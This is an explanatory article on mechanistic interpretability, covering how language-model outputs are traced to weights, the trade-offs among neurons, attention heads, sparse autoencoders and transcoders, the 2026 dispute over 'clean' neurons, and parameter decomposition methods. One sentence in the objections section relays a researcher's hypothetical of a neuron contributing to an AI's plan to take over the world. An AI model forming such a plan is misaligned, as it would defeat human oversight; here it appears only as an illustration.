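# Tracing a neural network's answers to its weights, and naming what those weights do

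## What it means to say that an answer used certain weights

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a very large number of examples until the outputs are right often enough. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Some researchers in this field start from the weights. They divide the weights into parts, measure how much each part contributed to a given answer, and describe in ordinary words what each part does.

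Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, mention two practical reasons for tracing a model's answers to its weights. A developer who wants to change one behaviour precisely has to know which weights to edit, and anyone who wants to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar data needs to know what computation it will run on those data.

### How a language model produces an answer

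Most of this research concerns language models. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the textbook's example, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred such runs. The question of which weights were used applies to each run separately, so researchers usually study one token at one place in one text.

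The same textbook defines a parameter as a single number that training sets and the network uses in its computations. Models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions. Strictly, parameters also include biases, which the network adds rather than multiplies by, but researchers in this field mostly use "parameter" and "weight" as synonyms. An activation is a signal that the network computes for a particular input, so activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

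Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many similar layers. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained for their study is a small example, with about 67 million weights and four layers. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Each layer then computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and writes to it, so a later layer can use what an earlier one wrote.

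The first half of each layer consists of attention heads, six in this model, which move information between tokens. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* shows why they are needed with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" means the road, so the model has to draw on other words to represent "it". A head does this with four weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. The first three turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the results into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The fourth matrix writes the mixture into the current token's stream. Much of the literature unfortunately calls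 the proportions "attention weights", but they are activations, because the network computes them anew for each input.

The other half of the layer is a feedforward network, also called an MLP, which works on each token separately. One matrix turns the 768 numbers of the stream into 3,072. A simple function then suppresses most of the negative ones, and a second matrix turns the 3,072 back into 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. Each of the 3,072 intermediate units is a neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each of the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

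### Every weight takes part in every answer

The first feedforward matrix in each layer of this small model holds 768 × 3,072 weights, about 2.4 million, and the model multiplies each of them by some number for every token it processes. It uses the same weights whether the text is about crowns or tax law. Some large models send each token through only some of their matrices, which narrows the search, but they still use every weight in the matrices selected. Taken literally, then, saying that an answer used certain weights doesn't distinguish them from the rest, because the answer used practically all of them.

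A more useful definition has to let some weights count as unused. Bushnaq and colleagues base theirs on removal. If a network does not use certain weights on a given input, it should be possible to ablate them (remove them wholly or partly) without changing the output. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of them work, gives an example in its *Paper Summary* of the study. A model's weights may encode both that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. When a text calls for neither fact, removing that knowledge from the weights should leave the prediction unchanged.

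Someone who wants to remove part of the weights first has to decide what counts as a part, and the weights come as one long list of numbers with no obvious divisions. A matrix with four weights shows why this choice matters. Let W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], written row by row, and let the incoming signal be (1, 1). The first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the output is (3, 3).

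Now divide W into two pieces that add up to it:

W = 1.5 × [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + 0.5 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

On the input (1, 1), the first piece produces (3, 3), which is the whole output. The second produces (0, 0), so deleting it would not change this output. The products of its weights and the inputs cancel, although none of those numbers is zero. Under this division, the answer used one of the two pieces.

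We can equally well divide W by rows, into [[2, 1], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [1, 2]]. The first produces (3, 0) and the second (0, 3), and both are needed to produce the output. The answer to "what was used?" has changed even though the weights, input and output are the same.

It would be natural to conclude that the first division is the better one, since it finds a part to leave out. Another input reverses the verdict:

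| Input | Output of W | Contributions, first division | Contributions, division by rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) and (0, 0) | (3, 0) and (0, 3) |
| (1, −2) | (0, −3) | (−1.5, −1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) and (0, −3) |

For (1, −2), the division by rows leaves one part idle, while the first division needs both parts. Which division gives the shorter account depends on the signals the matrix tends to receive, and these cannot be determined from the four weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the general point that a weight matrix has many decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which of them correspond to mechanisms the model uses. The paper uses the model's activations to constrain the choice.

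### Read directions and write directions

All four pieces in the example are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind of piece a matrix can be divided into. A rank-one matrix, written u vᵀ, reads one direction of the incoming signal, v, and writes one direction of the outgoing signal, u. Given an input x, it multiplies x and v entry by entry and adds up the products to get a single number, v · x. Its output is u multiplied by that number.

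The piece 0.5 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] reads the direction (1, −1), which means it takes the difference between the two incoming numbers. For the input (1, 1) the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the piece writes nothing. The input is orthogonal, or at right angles, to the read direction. Bushnaq and colleagues list this as one way weights go unused in real networks, since the weights read from directions that the activations on that input do not occupy. Another way is for a neuron to have an activation of zero, which leaves its outgoing weights with no signal to carry.

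Rank-one pieces have become a common unit in this research, and a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix is called a subcomponent. Requiring the pieces to be rank one does not determine a unique division, since both divisions in the example meet that requirement. It does not fix the number of pieces either. The pieces [[1, 1], [1, 1]], [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]] also add up to W, and all three contribute on the input (1, 1). Methods that learn a division from data therefore need further criteria, such as using as few pieces as possible on each input.

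One might hope to avoid the whole problem by giving credit to individual weights, the 2s and 1s themselves. An observation by Elhage and colleagues counts against this. The residual stream has no preferred set of axes: one could rotate it, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. After such a rotation the individual numbers in those matrices would be different and every prediction would be the same. A list of the most important single weights would thus depend in part on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. (Neurons are in a better position here, because the function between the two feedforward matrices acts on each neuron separately and so ties the computation to those particular axes.)

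Even after a network's weights have been divided into subcomponents, "used" can mean two things, and Bushnaq and colleagues measure both. The first is how strongly the incoming signal engages a subcomponent, which depends only on what happens at that subcomponent's weight matrix. The second, which they call causal importance, is an estimate between 0 and 1 of whether the model's final output needs the subcomponent on that input. The two can differ because later parts of the network may suppress the effect of a subcomponent that responds strongly. The second meaning is the relevant one for claims about what produced an answer, but it is harder to establish because it involves everything that happens between the matrix and the output.

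### Four questions about one answer

Researchers use "attribution" for answers to several questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Suppose a model, given the text "the princess lost", assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his".

A simple way to find out which parts of the input mattered, described in the Bau Lab's *Week 7* (course notes on attribution), is to remove one token at a time, run the model again and record how far the probability of the output falls. This might show, for example, that the word "princess" made the difference. The notes caution that all such results identify what information the model used, but not how it processed that information. Replacing "France" with "Italy" in "The capital of France is" should change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", but confirming this doesn't show how the model produces either answer.

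Asking which training examples mattered is a question about the model's history. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying the examples that most influenced a given output. In our case, the answer might be that "her" became likely because the training text included fairy tales with "princess" and "her" in the same sentence. The method gives different parameters different importance when it ranks the training examples, but it does not attribute the output to weights, as the title could suggest.

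The remaining two questions are which activations inside the network carried the information and which weights did the computing. Goodfire's summary illustrates both with the sentence about the princess. The activations carried a signal for femaleness, which passes through attention from "princess" to the later position where the model predicts the pronoun. The weights that did the computing were the subcomponents that route this signal forward, and others that detect the verb "lost" and raise the probability of object pronouns, including "her".

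Cao and colleagues distinguish activations, which represent information, from weights, which read it, transform it and write new information. Finding a femaleness signal in the activations at some layer reveals only an intermediate result, which several different computations could have produced.

There is also some evidence that a network's activations can be neatly organized without its weights being organized the same way. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several hidden factors vary independently, so the right computation is known exactly. The networks represented the factors in separate, orthogonal parts of the residual stream. The attention heads need not divide the work along the same lines, because the task constrains only their total contribution. The result doesn't show how often this mismatch occurs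 in models of natural language, but it is a reason to treat the question about weights as separate from the question about activations.

### Parts that do several jobs

Even if we agree on how to divide the network, for instance into neurons, we face a second obstacle when we try to say what a part does. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found many neurons with a plain meaning, such as detectors for curves at a particular angle. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether a shared visual property explained this combination, but the neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny bonnets as separate things. A part that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic.

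Polysemantic parts make attribution harder, as well as naming. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered individually. A high score for that weight would leave open which of the 25 connections the answer used.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as femaleness or a curved edge, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the shortage of dimensions with a 50-layer transformer. Halfway through it, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one, and they all have to pass information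 through that stream.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, but the features can then interfere with each other. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but three can be spaced 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with a feature assigned to each. When only the first feature is present, the signal is (1, 0). A subcomponent that reads the first direction gets 1, as it should, but subcomponents that read the second and third directions get −0.5 each, although their features are absent. If a later step discards negative values, this interference does no harm, and the network has stored three features in two dimensions. This works as long as few features are present at once.

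Many subcomponents will therefore respond to some degree on any input without mattering to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this, and it is one reason they distinguish a subcomponent's response from its causal importance.

### A division, a score and a name

The work therefore aims to produce a division of the network into parts, a score for how much each part contributed to a given answer, and a name for what each part does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists the steps in a similar order: decomposing the network, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions.

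The matrix W can be divided into a piece that responds to the sum of the two incoming numbers and a piece that responds to their difference. On the input (1, 1), the first piece gets the whole score and the second gets none, and "sum" and "difference" are fair names for them. Dividing W by rows would give different scores and require different names, with no mistake in the arithmetic. The scores and names therefore depend on the choice of parts, and in a real network nobody can read the right choice off the weights. The obvious place to start is with the units that the designers built in, the neurons and the attention heads.

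## Choosing the parts: neurons, attention heads and learned features

A neuron is a convenient part to choose because the network's architecture already defines its boundaries. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained, each neuron has 768 incoming weights in the first feedforward matrix and 768 outgoing weights in the second. It reads one direction of the residual stream, computes a single activation from it, and writes one direction back, scaled by that activation. Crediting a neuron therefore means crediting 1,536 particular weights, which can be identified without any extra training.

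### Neurons joined into circuits

Olah and colleagues built a research programme on this idea in 2020. They proposed that a network consists of features, which are often simply neurons, joined by weights into circuits. They called these claims speculative. Their evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier where they had found curve detectors.

To show that certain neurons detect curves, researchers generated images that excite each neuron as much as possible, and got curves. The photographs that most excited each neuron also contained curves at the angle it was expected to detect. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle began to respond.

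The team also examined the connections between neurons, because a label can fit a neuron's responses without explaining how the weights produce them. The weights that link an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. The large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron responds when the earlier one finds pieces of curve in the right places. Neurons in the next layer that detect circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors. The team then set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

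Few later accounts of a part rest on as many kinds of evidence, but this one still had gaps. Many smaller weights had no known role. The 5 × 5 grids also came from multiplying two successive sets of weights, which ignores a step between them that discards negative values.

The neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars did not fit this programme because it responds to a mixture of unrelated features. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network with such neurons into one with pure features, or train networks without such neurons. Much of the field tried the first approach, assuming that superposition had caused the mixture.

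A neuron can be polysemantic even when its layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways this can happen. In the simplest, a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one as the direction (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but the first neuron responds to both. Someone who wants parts that each respond to one feature needs different axes here, but has no reason to look for more features than there are neurons.

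### Computations that span several heads

Attention heads are the other ready-made parts. Each head has its own query, key, value and output weights, so listing the weights behind a head is as easy as listing those behind a neuron. But a head may not perform a complete task by itself. The layer adds up its heads' outputs before passing them to later layers, so the heads affect the model's predictions only through that sum.

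Suppose a later neuron responds to the share of British spellings in the last hundred words. One attention head might average over the nearest thirty words and another over the seventy before them. Neither head's output alone gives the share for all hundred words, so separate scores for the two heads would each describe only part of one measurement.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports a computation of this kind in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Heads are hard to combine because each token's share of attention is a fraction. The numerator depends on how well that token's key matches the query, and the denominator adds up the same quantity over all the tokens the head can see, so every token affects every other token's share. Some heads, however, spread their attention broadly over positions and depend little on content. For these heads the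 denominator stays close to its average, so the researchers measured it on one calibration text and treated it as a constant.

When the denominators are held fixed, each token contributes a separate term, and the terms from several heads can be added together. This sum, which the paper calls the contextual circuit, approximates the heads' joint influence on later neurons. The researchers used it to find neurons in the first layer that respond to properties of the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

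The mismatch between heads and computations, already seen in transformers trained on artificial sequences, thus also arises in GPT-2 Small, a model of natural language, at least for heads with stable denominators. The approximation does not cover heads that pick out particular words by their content. Researchers sometimes call the general problem attention superposition. In a July 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have ranked it well behind ordinary superposition and the difficulty of scaling to large models.

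### Learned features and substitute layers

Since neurons seemed overloaded, many researchers trained a second network to find better parts. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector of activations x and computes a longer list of feature activations:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a trained matrix, b_pre and b_enc are trained offsets, and g is typically a function that sets negative values to zero. Another trained matrix rebuilds x from f. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and keeps the number of active features small, so each x is rebuilt as a sum of a few features from a large set. These features describe the signal at one place in the network, not the weights that produced it.

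A transcoder comes closer to the computation because it imitates what a layer does. The researcher runs the original model on a large amount of text and records the vectors that enter and leave a feedforward layer for every token. The transcoder then learns to produce the outgoing vector from the incoming one. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, and training again keeps most of them inactive on any one token. Each unit is a learned feature with a read direction and a write direction. To see how strongly an earlier feature can drive a later one directly through the residual stream, the researcher multiplies the earlier feature's write direction by the later feature's read direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

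If several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, separate transcoders will represent it with a chain of nearly identical features. A cross-layer transcoder shortens the chain because each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that feedforward layer and all later ones. For example, the substitute for the fifth layer's output is the sum of contributions from features in layers one to five. The researcher trains all the layers together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic based their 2025 circuit-tracing method on this design, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to reproduce it.

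Putting these substitutes in place of the feedforward layers gives a replacement model. Without correction, it drifts away from the original, because a small error in an early layer changes what the later layers receive. Researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention proportions and the factors by which it rescales its signals, and hold these fixed in the replacement. At each layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the substitute's. The replacement model then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt. Because the proportions and factors are fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions, which makes the contributions easy to score.

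For example, suppose a layer outputs (3, 1) for some token, and the two active features of its substitute contribute (2.5, 0) and (0, 0.8). The features sum to (2.5, 0.8), so the error term is the remaining (0.5, 0.2). If a later part of the model adds the two numbers in the layer's output, it gets 4, of which 3.3 comes from the features and 0.7 from the error term. That 0.7 is a real part of the model's computation, but it comes from no feature, and nobody knows how to name it. The error term guarantees that the substitute matches the original's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are good. The size of the error terms is more informative.

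Sparse autoencoders had large errors in 2024. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders at a single layer usually made a language model predict no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires such substitutes at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq extrapolated from published scaling curves. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to find the right curve for a given model. The estimate is two years old and does not cover transcoders.

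A more accurate substitute would shrink the error terms, but it could still compute its output differently from the original. Suppose a feedforward layer receives two whole numbers, each marked in its own set of slots, and outputs their sum using two neurons, one for each number. A transcoder trained on pairs of numbers from 1 to 3 could instead learn nine features, one for each pair, that each output a memorized answer, such as 5 for the pair 2 and 3. This lookup table is right on all the training data and needs only one active feature where the original needs two neurons, so a training procedure that rewards sparsity will favor it. But if the numbers are 4 and 1, the original outputs 5, while the transcoder has no feature for that pair.

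For the same reason, a developer who finds the feature for 2 and 3 can't edit it in the original model. The feature's weights belong to the transcoder, and the original has only the two neurons, which also take part in every other sum. An attribution to transcoder features can therefore help someone guess what the original computes, but it does not identify the weights responsible. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with a division of the model's own weights.

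*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey for general readers, reports that enthusiasm for learned features had faded by 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. The survey doesn't measure how common these failures were, but by then there was good reason to check whether neurons were really such bad units of analysis.

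### Neurons compared with learned features

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran this check on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has about eight billion weights. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers", it should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of the benchmark's four sentence templates, the researchers scored the parts on 300 pairs of sentences, with a singular subject in one sentence and a plural subject in the other. They kept the highest-scoring parts as a circuit and tested it on 40 further pairs.

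Their measure starts with the score that the model gives the correct verb form, minus the score it gives the incorrect one. To test a circuit, they replace the activation of every part outside it with that part's average over the dataset, then see how much of the difference remains:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

The baseline is the difference that remains when they replace all the parts with their averages. They also do the reverse, replacing only the parts inside the circuit, and use the same formula to calculate what they call completeness. Suppose the full model gives a difference of 4, the baseline is 0, the circuit alone gives 3.8, and everything except the circuit gives 0.2. Then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so despite the name, a lower completeness score is better.

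Much of the neurons' bad reputation came from earlier comparisons that used the individual coordinates of a feedforward layer's output. That output is a vector in the residual stream, where the choice of axes is arbitrary. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before the last feedforward matrix mixes them, and this made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features still needed somewhat fewer parts than circuits made of neurons. This gap closed when the researchers switched their scoring method from Integrated Gradients to RelP. RelP needs one backward pass through the network, while Integrated Gradients needed ten in their setup. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers report supporting results for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for scores calculated without matched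 pairs of sentences.

Arora and colleagues also looked at a task that Anthropic's researchers had studied with cross-layer transcoders, in which the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. In the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons that carry out single steps, such as going from the city to the state, and they could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

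Neurons also have no error terms and need no extra training. Learned features have two further problems, which Arora and colleagues mention as sources of polysemanticity. In feature splitting, one concept splits into several narrower features. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general feature should cover, so the general feature doesn't activate when its label suggests it should.

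On these tasks, then, there is little reason to use a substitute for neurons. But the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The 200 neurons account for a preference between two verb forms in sentences built from templates, not for everything that goes into predicting the next token. Setting the other parts to their averages is also a fairly gentle test, since a less favorable combination of changes might do more damage. And an unlabeled list of 200 neurons is not yet an explanation of how the model handles agreement.

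### The dispute over "clean" neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, published a long essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It started a public dispute over whether individual neurons have meanings that people can name. Cammarata argues that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without untangling them first. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

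Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron for cats and cars, which he now thinks responds to pointed or V-shaped outlines. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pool tables are some evidence for his description, because one invented to cover cats and cars would have no particular reason to fit them. However, Olah and colleagues had also listed cat legs among the things the neuron responds to, and those are less obviously V-shaped. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

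The late layers of InceptionV1 had seemed even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons in the last one. Cammarata blames the network's architecture and the weak tools of the time. He writes that with ordinary architectural improvements, and no change to the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. If he is right, superposition was the wrong explanation for the field's standard example. Superposition could still occur in language models, which have to represent a far wider range of things.

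Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related patterns during training. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives his example of a neuron that responds first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call this neuron polysemantic. Its training history connects the two, but predicting when the neuron will fire still requires knowing about both.

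#### What the percentages count

The essay's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. According to IBTimes UK, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive pole and a negative one. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can have either sign. A positive activation adds the neuron's write direction to the residual stream, and a negative activation subtracts it.

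Counting poles makes sense if a neuron's two poles respond to different things, but it also makes the figures look better. A neuron whose positive pole responds to legal language and whose negative pole responds to recipes would count as two poles with one job each, even though both poles use the same outgoing weights. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one job at each pole, and many of those have two jobs in total.

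Press reports have compared these figures with a much lower one from 2023, when Cammarata worked on automated interpretability at OpenAI. That project covered the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and its success rate is usually given as 1.7%. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this is the share of neurons (5,203) for which the automatically written explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in activation. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has now re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning.

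| Model and year of audit | What was counted | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | The explanation accounts for over half the variance in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 randomly chosen neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job | About 90% |

Better tools presumably account for some of the rise from 1.7% to 70% between the two audits of GPT-2 XL, but the test also changed. A neuron can have one main meaning while its explanation predicts its activations poorly, for example because the explanation leaves out how strongly the neuron will respond to each case. That neuron would fail the 2023 test but could pass the 2026 test. Cleaner neurons can't explain the rise, because both audits studied the same network, and neither can sampling error, which is only about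 four percentage points either way for 500 neurons. Going from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-32B changes both the model and the unit of counting.

An older result shows how much the share of explainable neurons depends on the test. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarizes a study that tested whether a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for what activates a neuron. In ordinary models, 35% of the neurons passed, about twenty times the figure from 2023, even without any AI help. Changing the function that acts on the neurons raised the share to 60%, but may have hidden other features.

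#### Objections and further measurements

Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee understanding all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different, even a plan to take over the world, when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

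A passage in the Cammarata essay that *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes comes closest to answering the question of looseness. He writes that he has stopped thinking of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them as controlling what flows through the network. He concludes that "monosemanticity is almost the wrong question", and that it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. This is a reasonable way to think about neurons, but it weakens the headline figure, because an audit that counts "main jobs" is still based on the older question. It also doesn't resolve Nanda's worry about combinations, because even accurate labels for single neurons don't describe what several neurons do together.

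In November, Curt Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata's released a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes the companion's three main findings: removing most of the weaker neuron activations does little harm to the model, most neurons have a single grouping of contexts and reasons for firing, and automatically written explanations predict how neurons behave. The last finding is closer to the 2023 test than a count of main jobs is.

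The finding about weak activations comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feedforward layer is made up of many smaller networks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. They left unchanged one expert that processes every token. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

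The same post then measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within a 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token, so larger models are harder to trace even though they need a smaller share of their neurons. These counts come from keeping the most strongly activated neurons. A better selection might need fewer, because a neuron can respond strongly without affecting the output. Still, Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons can explain why a model prefers one verb form to another, while preserving the largest Gemma 3's predictions as a whole takes about a fifth of its neurons.

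Mixture-of-experts models may be easier to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared neurons in experts with neurons in ordinary feedforward layers by training simple classifiers to recognise properties of a text from only a few neurons at a time. Neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the models sent each token through a smaller proportion of their experts. They propose using the whole expert as a unit of analysis. This leaves fewer parts to examine, but an expert's score doesn't show which of its many neurons contributed to the answer.

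None of this research on neurons helps with attention, where heads remain the only ready-made part. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicted that no single tool will win. He considers feedforward layers fairly sparse and tractable already, and would use learned features for the residual stream and a decomposition of the weights for attention. Goodfire develops several of these methods, so he is not a neutral judge, but the division fits the known weaknesses of each kind of part:

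| Part | What is counted | Made of the model's own weights? | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The activation of one unit in a feedforward layer | Yes, its incoming and outgoing weights | It may respond to several things, and a whole prediction involves very many neurons |
| Neuron pole | The positive or the negative activations of one neuron | Yes, but both poles share the same weights | A neuron can have a different job at each pole, and an edit to its weights affects both |
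| Attention head | The output of one head | Yes, its query, key, value and output weights | One computation may span several heads |
| Expert | The output of one small network in a mixture-of-experts layer | Yes, all the weights of that network | One score covers many neurons |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | A learned direction in the activations at one place | No | It describes a signal and not the computation behind it, and the rebuilt signal has errors |
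| Transcoder feature | A unit in a substitute for one feedforward layer | No | Error terms remain, and the substitute may reach the same output in another way |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | A unit that reads at one layer and writes to that layer and later ones | No | It has the same problems as a transcoder feature, and may also skip steps that the original carries out in between |

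## Splitting a trained model's weight matrices into parts

In parameter decomposition, researchers train a set of pieces that add up to a trained model's weight matrices, without changing the model itself. They train the pieces so that only a few matter on any one input. The aim is to find parts that consist of the model's own weights and have boundaries learned from data. Neurons and attention heads also consist of the model's own weights, but the architecture fixes their boundaries before training begins. Transcoder features get their boundaries from data, but they belong to a substitute network.

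Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They write all of a network's weights as one long vector. Training adjusts this vector, so it is a natural place to look for what the network has learned. They split it into components, which are vectors of the same length that add up to the original. Since a component can have nonzero entries anywhere, it can describe a computation that spans several neurons, heads or layers. A network might store even a single fact, such as the colour of the sky, in this scattered way.

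### Four demands on the parts

Bushnaq and colleagues published the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition, in May 2026. They abbreviate it VPD because their first method had already taken the letters APD. They train the parts to meet four demands:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- On any input, the network needs as few of the parts as possible.
- The parts that it does not need can be ablated, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
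- Each part is as simple as possible.

Without any one of these requirements, a useless answer would qualify. If the parts did not have to be simple, the whole network could count as one part. If the network could use any number of parts, a list of all its neurons would qualify. If the parts did not have to add up to the weights, the result could be a substitute network with the same faults as a transcoder. Adding up to the weights is a stricter requirement than matching the model's behaviour, because two networks with different weights can behave identically. The requirement about combinations rules out less obvious errors, and researchers added it last. The first method, in January 2025, had only the other three.

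### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

For each input, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) first estimates each component's contribution from gradients, which measure how much the output would change after a tiny change in each weight. It then runs the network with the sum of only the highest-scoring components as its weights, and adjusts those components to bring the output closer to the original model's. The researcher chooses in advance how many components to keep. Other terms in the training loss pull the sum of all components towards the original weights and push each component towards low rank, so that it reads from and writes to few directions.

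Braun and colleagues tried APD on toy networks. One network compresses several features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features and then reconstructs them, so it has to store them in superposition. APD recovered one component per feature, with a small error.

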